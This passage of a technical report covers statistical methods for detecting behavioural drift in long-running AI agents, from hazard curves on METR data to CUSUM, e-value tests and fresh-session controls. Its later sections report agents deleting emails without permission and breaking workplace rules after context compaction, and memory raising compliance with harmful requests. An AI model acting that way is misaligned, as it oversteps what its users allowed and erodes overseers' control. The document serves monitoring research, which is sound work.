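Hamilton (2026) fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The hazard is proportional to t^(κ − 1), so it is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The hazard at 100 minutes is 40% of the hazard at 10 minutes if κ is 0.6, and 23% if κ is 0.37. Hamilton interpreted the estimates to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that the drop is larger for humans.

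In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this conclusion and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential one, which is a special case of it, but Ord found it convincing that κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's and found that each fitted better for seven models, so the data do not favour either. The curves agree closely at moderate success rates but differ greatly at very high ones. According to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

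A few failures on easy tasks can strongly affect the shape of the curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the curve flatter, which in survival terms means a hazard that starts high and falls quickly. Those failures could come from a badly worded task or a broken tool, and may have nothing to do with how agents progress through long tasks.

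Hamilton acknowledged that METR's data cannot separate the effect of time from that of difficulty. But Hamilton's conclusion and Ord's change of mind both rely on inferring that the hazard falls within each task because it falls in the combined curve. The table of low-risk and high-risk tasks shows why that inference can be wrong.

### Why the curve cannot show the direction

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves cannot show whether the hazard falls within tasks. The simplest case takes one line of calculus. Suppose every task has a constant hazard λ per minute, and that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate on tasks of length t is

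∫ e^(−λt) · h e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h).

This is METR's curve with β = 1. If h is 60 minutes, the combined curve's hazard falls from 1/60 per minute at the start to 1/120 per minute at minute 60, even though each task's hazard is constant.

The general result uses a model in which a task of length t has success probability

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k).

Here k describes the hazard within a task, just as κ describes it for the combined curve. Z measures how risky a task is for its length, and has the same distribution for short and long tasks. Zhao showed that for any k at least as large as β, a suitable distribution of Z produces a METR curve with slope β. If β is 0.8, the hazard within tasks could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). All three can give exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

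For a Weibull curve, k is at least κ. An estimate of κ = 0.6 therefore rules out a hazard that falls faster than a Weibull hazard with shape 0.6, but not a constant or rising one. Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards, and a Weibull fit to the combined results gave κ = 0.53, which looks like a steep decline.

Under this model, however, only a hazard that rises within tasks can produce a β above 1. On METR's curve, β is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at that boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

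### Comparing one run with two

Repeated runs show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If every three-hour task has a 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time, even though the success rate for single runs is still 50%.

The link to the hazard comes from squaring p. For one task, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

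p² = exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k).

Getting through two runs of a task without failure is as likely as getting through one run of a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, the factor is exactly 2, because surviving two separate one-hour runs is as likely as surviving one two-hour run. The factor is below 2 if the hazard rises during a run, because the second hour is riskier than the first, and above 2 if the hazard falls.

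Zhao's procedure has five steps:

1. For each task, calculate the share of runs that succeeded. Four successes in six runs give 67%.
2. Calculate the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. Here it is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 40%.
3. Fit METR's curve to the single-run shares.
4. Keep the slope of the curve and shift it along the logarithmic time axis until it fits the two-run shares.
5. Convert the shift into a factor and compare that factor with 2.

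The next table applies the formulas to a METR curve with β = 0.8, at the length where a single run succeeds half the time.

| Hazard within each task | Single run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 2.4 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | 2 |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 1.4 |

In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task often have the same outcome. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, two runs would both succeed on 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 42% of the tasks, close to the bottom row of the table. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that, across all task lengths and 26 models, 83% of sets of repeated runs had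 the same outcome every time. Nguyen and Fithian would expect about 60% if outcomes depended only on the model and the task's length.

Tasks that take humans the same time must therefore differ a great deal in difficulty. These differences flatten METR's combined curve, so the success rate within each task must fall more steeply with length than that curve does.

### Results on METR's two data releases

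METR has published run-level data in two releases, Time Horizon 1.0 with 170 tasks and Time Horizon 1.1 with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second isn't an independent check of the first. Zhao analysed 33 models in the first release and 20 in the second.

In the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence, no model's 95% interval for the factor lay entirely above 2, so these analyses gave no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, most intervals lay entirely below 2. GPT-5's factor was 1.21 in the first release (95% interval 1.08 to 1.39) and 1.38 in the second (1.20 to 1.69). The table shows how many of the strongest models had intervals below 2 under different choices of data.

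| Runs and tasks included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed with human attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks whose human time is an expert's estimate | no result | 0 of 6 |

The last two rows weaken the result for the second release. The intervals are wider because each subset has fewer tasks, but the estimates also changed. Across all eligible models, the median factor was 1.58 with all tasks, 1.72 with timed tasks and 1.97 with tasks that had estimated times. Both subsets gave a higher median than the full set, which suggests that combining the two kinds of task may produce part of the apparent rise in hazard. However, the set with estimated times covered fewer models, so the medians are not fully comparable. Zhao names errors in the human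 times and the mix of tasks as possible explanations but does not settle on either.

The method also depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify.

Runs of the same task have to be independent. If a server fault makes several runs fail together, their results agree for a reason unrelated to difficulty, and the hazard seems to rise. The second row of the table addresses this by comparing only runs from different batches, which Zhao defined by gaps of at least an hour between starting times. A fault that lasts for days would still bias the comparison. For the estimated hazard of one of the strongest models in the first release to become constant, the leftover correlation between runs would have to be between 0.57 and 0.77. Zhao estimated the extra correlation within batches for this group at 0.17, but with an interval from −0.43 to 0.82.

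Another assumption is that risk per minute varies as much among long tasks as among short ones. The choice of which tasks to run more than once must not make this variation differ between the two groups. In one of Zhao's theoretical examples, tasks the agent was likely to fail entered the analysis more often, and a constant hazard gave a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.

Random error in the human times would tend to make the factor too large, so correcting for it would strengthen the evidence for a rising hazard. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between one-third and three times a task's true length.

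The result does not depend on the Weibull formula. If the average hazard never increases over a task, doubling the length can at most double the total risk, so the factor must be at least 2. The procedure still relies on METR's formula for the combined curve. When Zhao tried a more flexible curve, the intervals became too wide to be useful.

Both releases also lack the newest models and the longest tasks. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

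### Harder steps or a changed policy

Even a well-established rise in the hazard would not show that an agent's policy had changed. Suppose an agent clears a shared drive, working through 300 old drafts and then 200 contracts. It wrongly deletes 0.1% of drafts and 0.4% of contracts, however long it has been working. Its hazard quadruples at file 301, but its policy is stationary once the situation summary includes the file type. A constant hazard would not show that the policy had stayed the same either, because an agent could become careless while its files become easier to judge.

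All of METR's data have this limitation. Zhao points out that k above 1 could mean either that the risk grows during a task, for example because errors cause more errors, or that tasks' difficulty for the agent increases faster than the time they take humans. The first reading assumes that a long task begins like a short one, but METR never observes the same task at two lengths.

There is also direct evidence that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI models and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of time. METR's half-hour tasks probably happen to be about as hard for models as its shorter ones. Read as a survival curve, the same results would mean that agents hardly ever fail between minute 2 and minute 30 and then begin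 to fail more often, which is less likely. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the longer tasks in newer versions could introduce more flat or steep stretches.

A better experiment would give the agent the same job at several lengths. For the shared drive, the evaluator could create jobs from the first 50, 100 and 200 files and run each many times. Success rates of 90%, 81% and 66% would fit a constant hazard, since 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. If the first two rates were the same but the agent completed only 50% of the 200-file jobs, the hazard would have risen in the second half.

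The evaluator could reverse the order of the files in half the runs to find out whether the files or the depth caused the rise. If the extra failures move to the start with the contracts, the contracts are harder. If they stay at the end, something about the later part of the run causes them, and the evaluator would still need the earlier controls to separate the effect of length from that of content.

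### Survival curves for a choice

The event in a survival curve can also be a decision by the agent, which makes the hazard a more direct measure of its policy. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, a workshop paper by Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, used a 20-step game based on studies of delayed gratification. At each step, the agent either waits for a reward or claims it at once, which ends the run. The researchers varied whether others could see the choice, what pressures the agent's persona was under and how the agent deliberated. They collected 84,540 runs from eight model families.

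The hazard here is the probability that the agent claims the reward at a given step after waiting at every earlier step. Because the options are the same at each step, a change in this probability is better evidence about the policy than a change in METR's success rates.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that final outcomes can hide when failures happen. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of claiming at each step will wait through all 20 steps in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰). An agent that claims at the first step in 64% of runs and never afterwards has the same final score. The first agent's survival curve declines steadily, while the second's drops once and then stays flat.

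Bogdanov and colleagues used discrete-time hazard regression to measure how each condition affected the risk. This is like the logistic regression on depth in the previous section, except that each run contributes one row of data for every step until it ends. A run in which the agent claims at step 8 contributes seven rows with no claim and one with a claim.

The reasons agents gave also varied with depth. Bogdanov and colleagues used seven categories to sort 13,780 explanations from agents that had claimed the reward. Explanations for early claims more often involved impulse, while those for later claims more often mentioned fatigue or weighed costs against benefits.

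Selection could also produce this pattern. If some models or personas are impulsive and claim early, few of them remain to explain a claim at step 15, so the mix of reasons would change over the course of the game even if each agent's reasons stayed the same. Comparing early and late explanations from the same model in the same condition would remove most of this effect. However, an agent at step 15 would still differ from one at an earlier step because its context shows that it has waited longer and, in a 20-step game, it has fewer steps left to wait.

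## Testing a single long run or a live deployment

Suppose the shared-drive agent has worked for one company for three months. It has written notes to itself, the software has summarised its context many times, and its users have learned its habits. An evaluator can't start 200 independent runs with that history, so the tests for repeated runs don't apply directly. The evaluator can only read the log of that one run and send the agent new probes.

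### Time-series tests on an agent's log

Economists often have to work with a single series, because a country has only one history of prices. Their standard tests look for a unit root. In the simplest model,

yₜ = ρ · yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ε is random noise. If ρ is between −1 and 1, the effect of each shock fades and the series keeps returning to its mean. If ρ is 1, the series has a unit root. It is then a random walk, in which every shock has a permanent effect.

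The augmented Dickey–Fuller test starts from the null hypothesis that the series has a unit root. It fits

Δyₜ = α + γ · yₜ₋₁ + δ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + δₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ,

where Δy is the change from one step to the next and γ is ρ − 1. The lagged changes allow for short-term correlation. A t-statistic for γ below about −2.86 rejects the unit root at the 5% level in a long series.

The KPSS test starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the series is stationary. It adds up the deviations from the mean, writing Sₜ for the total up to step t, and calculates

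KPSS = Σ Sₜ² / (T² · σ̂²),

where T is the number of steps and σ̂² estimates the long-run variance of the noise. If the level shifts partway through, deviations in the same direction pile up and the statistic grows. Values above 0.463 reject stationarity at the 5% level.

The choice of null hypothesis matters because a test rejects it only when the evidence against it is strong. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt argue in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root* that economists may have failed to reject unit roots simply because their data were not very informative. Amano and van Norden found in simulations for *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof* (1992) that using the KPSS test together with a standard unit-root test could reduce wrong conclusions.

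| Dickey–Fuller | KPSS | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Does not reject | No sign of a shift in the series |
| Does not reject | Rejects | The series wanders |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | Too little information |
| Rejects | Rejects | A shift in level, or correlation that the tests did not allow for |

The Dickey–Fuller test is almost useless for yes-or-no actions. Its null hypothesis is a unit root, as in a random walk, whose variance grows without limit. A series of zeros and ones has a variance of at most 0.25, so the null hypothesis is false from the start. Suppose the agent confirms 90% of its first 500 deletions and 60% of the next 500, with each decision independent of the others. The estimate of ρ would be about 0.12 and the t-statistic about −28, which very strongly rejects a unit root. An evaluator who took this as proof of stationarity would miss a fall of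 30 percentage points. The KPSS test would detect the fall, with a statistic of about 10.

Streaks can make KPSS reject stationarity even when the policy hasn't changed. For the agent described earlier that repeats its previous choice 90% of the time, the long-run variance is nine times the ordinary variance. If σ̂² were the ordinary variance, KPSS would wrongly reject stationarity in about 87% of long runs. The usual remedy is to include the covariances between nearby steps in σ̂². Including too few leaves false alarms, but including many can hide a real shift. In the example with the 30-point fall, including covariances up to ten lags would reduce the statistic from 10 to about 4.5.

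### From the series to the policy

An agent's actions can form a stationary series while its policy changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications but begins to approve them for different reasons. For example, it might at first approve 96% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones, and later 73% of each. If the two groups are the same size, the overall rate stays at 73%. An agent's actions can also change while its policy stays the same, as with the coding agent that reads files first and runs tests later.

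An evaluator can get closer to the policy by subtracting the rate expected in each situation:

residualₜ = aₜ − p(sₜ).

Here aₜ is 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it doesn't, and p(s) is its baseline rate of asking in situation s. If the policy is stationary and s includes everything the agent responds to, the residual averages zero whatever happened before, even if the mix of situations changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests monitoring for a change in the distribution of a score given the past. The evaluator should keep a separate series for each situation, because in the credit example the two groups' residuals would cancel out if combined.

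Existing monitors for running agents mostly use broader measures. *Agent Drift* (2026) adapts monitoring methods from conventional machine-learning systems to groups of agents. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) classifies prompts to detect when an agent may be departing from its intended persona, and can add a warning to the agent's context. Its detection test used 100 hand-written prompts with typical good and bad patterns, so the test is little evidence that it would detect a gradual change over three months of real work.

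### Finding a change with CUSUM

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, raises an alarm when small deviations in the same direction build up. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Suppose the agent on the shared drive normally skips confirmation for 10% of deletions, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 30%. The evaluator keeps a score that starts at zero, goes up by 4 each time the agent skips confirmation, goes down by 1 each time it asks, and never falls below zero. CUSUM raises an alarm when the score reaches 12.

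| Deletion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

The isolated lapse at deletion 3 has no lasting effect on the score, but the cluster of lapses from deletion 9 onwards triggers the alarm at deletion 14. The score was last at zero after deletion 8, so the best guess is that the policy changed just after that.

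If deletions are independent, this rule gives a false alarm every 348 deletions on average at the normal 10% rate, or roughly once a week for an agent that handles 50 deletions a day. If the rate rises to 30%, the rule raises the alarm after about 19 deletions, starting from a score of zero. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. Streaks would make false alarms more common, as they do with KPSS.

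### Tests that allow constant checking

An evaluator who repeats an ordinary 5% significance test every day will eventually have much more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this problem. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys one approach, which treats a test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

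For the hypothesis that the agent skips confirmation at most 10% of the time, the factor can be 3 for a lapse and 7/9 for a confirmation. At a rate of exactly 10%, its expected value is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1.

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The running product of e-values, called the wealth, is a test martingale if its expected next value under the null hypothesis always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The evaluator can therefore check after every deletion, reject the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment. The 14 deletions in the table include five lapses, which give a wealth of 3⁵ × (7/9)⁹ ≈ 25, enough to reject the hypothesis.

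This guarantee requires the chance of a lapse, given everything that has happened so far, to stay at or below 10%. The actions do not have to be independent, but if an agent tends to repeat itself, its chance of another lapse would exceed 10% after a lapse, even if its long-run lapse rate were 10%.

The test is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 100 deletions with the normal ten lapses, the wealth would be about 0.000009. If the rate then rose to 30%, the wealth would typically take about 95 more deletions to reach 20, compared with about 20 if it started at 1. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains how methods called e-detectors avoid this delay by starting a new product at every observation, so that evidence of a late change doesn't have to offset all the earlier evidence. CUSUM is a special case that keeps the largest of these products.

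E-detectors control the average time until a false alarm, not the chance of ever having one. With a threshold of 350, that average is at least 350 observations. A false alarm is still almost certain if the deployment runs long enough, so an alarm should lead to closer testing before anyone concludes that the policy has changed.

### Adapting a test from reinforcement learning

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Li and colleagues, tests whether the best policy has changed because the environment has. The method estimates a function Q(a, s), the expected total of future rewards, with later ones discounted, if an agent takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. For each candidate change point u in a series of length T, it estimates Q from the data before and after u and calculates

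√[u(T − u)/T²] · |Q̂(before) − Q̂(after)|.

The square root gives less weight to splits near the ends, where one of the estimates is based on little data. One version of the test averages the differences over the observed situations and actions, and two others take the largest difference. A bootstrap, which multiplies the estimation errors by random numbers, shows how large the statistic would be if there were no change.

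To test the agent's own behaviour, the evaluator can replace Q with the estimated probability of each action, π̂(a | s), and drop the rewards:

√[u(T − u)/T²] · |π̂(a | s, before) − π̂(a | s, after)|.

The bootstrap would then use the residuals defined above instead of the errors in predicted reward. This adaptation would need its own check for false alarms, because the proofs by Li and colleagues cover only Q. A change in the environment would no longer count as a change in the policy, as long as s includes everything about the new environment that the agent responds to.

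Their theory covers either many series or one very long series, but their main simulations used 25 or more series of 100 steps. The theory also assumes that the influence of early events fades. An agent that saves a mistaken note on its second day and reads it every morning may not meet this assumption.

### Silent model updates

Even a reliable alarm on the log can't distinguish a change in the agent from a change in the service behind it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) every hour for more than four months. They sent a fixed prompt, the letter "x", and recorded the log probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. Log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they used a permutation test to compare the averages from different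 periods. The provider Fireworks had the highest rate of suspected changes, at 2.2 per endpoint per year.

Many services don't reveal log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need them. It uses prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. At the lowest temperature setting, even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that one of the two answers disappears. The test found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. The provider's public log confirmed one of them, a redirection from one Mistral model to another. The overall rate was about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, at which about 45% of three-month deployments would have at least one change. The endpoints were inexpensive, so the rate may not apply to the most capable models.

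Other methods work on ordinary text. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of generated text with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. All these methods show that a model or its surrounding software has changed, but they don't show whether the agent now asks for confirmation less often.

*RADE* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of requests after every update and counting how often the type of outcome changes, such as when the agent acts alone instead of asking a person. The count needs a baseline, because a model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same request even without an update. If an unchanged agent asks 90% of the time and otherwise acts alone, two runs of the same request would have different outcomes 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Evaluators should therefore run the set twice on the same version before comparing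 versions.

### The fresh-session control

A fresh session on the same day provides a comparison that model updates also affect. For the shared drive, the procedure could be:

1. Fork the running agent, including its memory files and working folder.
2. Start a fresh session with the same model name, settings, tools and current instructions, but no accumulated history or memory.
3. Send both the same probe within a few minutes of each other, in random order.
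4. Score the replies without knowing which session produced them.
5. Discard both sessions, repeat with other probes, and run the procedure again on later dates.

Suppose the results are:

| | 1 March | 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running since 1 March | Asks in 90% of probes | Asks in 70% |
| Fresh session | Asks in 90% of probes | Asks in 80% |

The fresh sessions also fell by 10 points, which suggests that an update or another change in the service caused that part of the decline. The other 10 points come from the running agent's accumulated history, or from an interaction between that history and that change.

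A model update may affect long conversations differently from fresh sessions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If an update affected only long conversations, the fresh sessions would not change, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the update's effect to the agent's age. To detect this, the evaluator can save a copy of the long-running agent on, say, 1 April, probe it that day, and probe the same copy again on 1 June. The copy's history is the same on both dates, so a change in its answers must come from the model or the service.

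The evaluator can monitor the difference with a betting test. Richter, He and colleagues designed one in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024). It sends the same prompts to two models and compares scores for a behaviour, while a small neural network learns from earlier scores how to bet on the next ones. To test the method, they removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and measured how toxic their output was. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected almost 80% of the altered versions of a Llama model, even among those altered least, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

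With yes-or-no answers, a simpler bet needs no neural network. Let f be 1 if the fresh session asks and r be 1 if the running agent asks, with 0 otherwise. After each pair of probes, the evaluator multiplies the wealth by

1 + 0.5 · (f − r).

The factor is 1.5 if only the fresh session asks, 0.5 if only the running agent asks, and 1 if both or neither ask. Its expected value is 1 if both are equally likely to ask. When the true rates are 90% for the fresh session and 70% for the running agent, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 50 pairs. Richter and colleagues also allow for differences too small to matter. For a margin of five percentage points, the evaluator would divide each factor by 1.025, and detection would take about 83 pairs.

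Constant checking makes the test less powerful. If only the fresh session asks in ten pairs and only the running agent asks in two, the wealth is 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5² ≈ 14, which is not enough to reject the null hypothesis. The same split was significant in the permutation test described earlier, but the evaluator may run that test only once.

The result describes only one deployment, no matter how many probes the evaluator sends. A claim about long-running agents in general needs evidence from several deployments, ideally with the staggered starts described earlier.

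### Context summaries

Compaction is a likely reason for a running agent to behave differently from a fresh one. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Summer Yue's email incident with gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted emails without permission in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the user's instruction to wait. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the count from 30 to 13, so its loss explains much of the change but perhaps not all.

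Another experiment separates the effect of a missing rule from the effect of context length. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents workplace rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Across seven models, violations rose from 0% with the full context to 30% after compaction. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rules in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It broke them 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, but 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out an effect of length in a three-month deployment.

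Repeated compaction can produce what looks like gradual drift. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild software under three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule rarely returns. Selection may exaggerate the trend, because the later averages include only runs that compacted many times, and models differed greatly. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

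Salle and colleagues found that, in 44 real coding sessions, the next summary omitted 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a requirement from its files, but an instruction such as "ask before deleting" may exist only in the conversation. Task success is therefore weak evidence that the agent still has its instructions.

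The evaluator can test this cause by restoring the missing instruction in a copy of the running agent and repeating the probes. It also helps to have the software summarize the same history several times, since *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summaries vary more in length and content as contexts grow.

### Memory files and changing users

Memory can change an agent's behaviour even if every stored experience is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save lessons from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o's rate of carrying out harmful web requests rose from 37% to 51%, although its weights were fixed. When the researchers replaced the retrieved lessons with extra system instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%. This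 suggests that the increase came from the content of the memory rather than its length, though the extra text was not quite neutral because it elaborated on the agent's instructions.

Some of the rise reflects greater ability. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, the main reason in 38.9% of these cases was that the lessons had helped the agent produce the right output format. In those cases, the agent may have been just as willing to do harm before, but unable to complete the task.

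Memory can also cause a sudden change. In one customer service simulation from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. CUSUM is designed for this kind of change, which a straight-line trend would describe badly.

The evaluator can separate memory from the rest of the history by adding a third session to the fresh-session control.

| Session | Memory files | Context |
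|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Empty | New |
| Fresh with memory | Copied from the running agent | New |
| Running | Current | Current, including its summary |

Comparing the first two sessions shows the effect of memory. Any difference between the last two comes from the current context, including anything lost in the summary.

Users also change during a deployment. They may stop reading confirmation requests, give vaguer instructions, or be replaced by people with different habits. Identical probes remove differences in the current request, but the running agent's notes still reflect its past users. To study real requests, the company could send a random tenth of them to a fresh session with the same file access and current instructions. Both agents would then get requests from the same mix of users on the same days, so neither a change in users nor a model update could by itself explain a difference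 in how often the two agents ask for confirmation.

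## How far a passed test can be trusted

Suppose an evaluator gives the shared-drive agent the same probe at step 5 in 40 runs and at step 500 in 40 others. The agent asks before deleting in 36 of the early runs (90%) and 33 of the late ones (82.5%). The difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.33), but its 95% interval runs from a fall of 22.5 points to a rise of 7.5. An evaluator who reports that the policy did not change could therefore be missing a large drop in how often the agent asks.

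Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe the same mistake in a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. If one treatment had been better by the amount that mattered to doctors, the trial would have had only a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as if there were no difference. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

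### Testing for equivalence

Even a perfectly stable agent will rarely have identical rates in two samples, so an evaluator can't show that a change is exactly zero. The evaluator can instead choose a margin in advance, which is the largest change they would tolerate, and test whether the data rule out anything larger. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, traces this idea to a 1954 paper by Hodges and Lehmann.

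*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST). For a margin m, one test is of the hypothesis that the rate fell by m or more, and the other is of the hypothesis that it rose by m or more. If the evaluator can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can call the two rates equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m. The table applies a margin of five points to invented results.

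| Runs at each depth | Asks early | Asks late | 90% interval for the change | Significant at 5%? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 82.5% | −20.1 to +5.1 | No | Too little information |
| 1,000 | 90% | 89% | −3.3 to +1.3 | No | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 90% | 88.5% | −2.2 to −0.8 | Yes | A real change, but within the margin |
| 1,000 | 90% | 80% | −12.6 to −7.4 | Yes | A change larger than the margin |

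The third row also occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 language models solved puzzles in English and in Korean. All 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of ten points, although four of them showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

If asking more often would do no harm, the evaluator only needs to test for a fall in how often the agent asks. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. The agent passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −5, wherever the upper end is.

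Almost any agent would pass with a wide enough margin, so the evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results and justify it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five points because its groups of models differed by 30 to 48 points, and repeated the tests with margins of three and seven. That reason is sensible for ranking models, but a safety margin should depend on the harm a change could do. If the shared-drive agent handles 50 deletions a day, a five-point margin allows up to 2.5 more unconfirmed deletions a day. The same margin would be far too wide for a test of whether the agent sends confidential files to strangers.

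An equivalence test also covers only the average, so opposite changes can cancel out, as in the earlier credit example. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers were right only in one version and 8.5% only in the other. The evaluator should therefore test important situations separately.

### How many runs a test needs

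To detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent runs at each depth. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a rise in violations from 5% to 10%, this is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 runs.

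For an equivalence test, the evaluator replaces the denominator with the squared distance between the true change and the margin. If the true change is zero, the two numbers in the first bracket become 1.645 and 1.28. A non-inferiority test uses 1.645 and 0.84.

| Aim, with 80% power | Runs at each depth |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 10% to 20% | 200 |
| Detect a rise from 5% to 10% | 430 |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
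| Detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Show that a 90% rate changes by less than 5 points, if it does not change | 620 |
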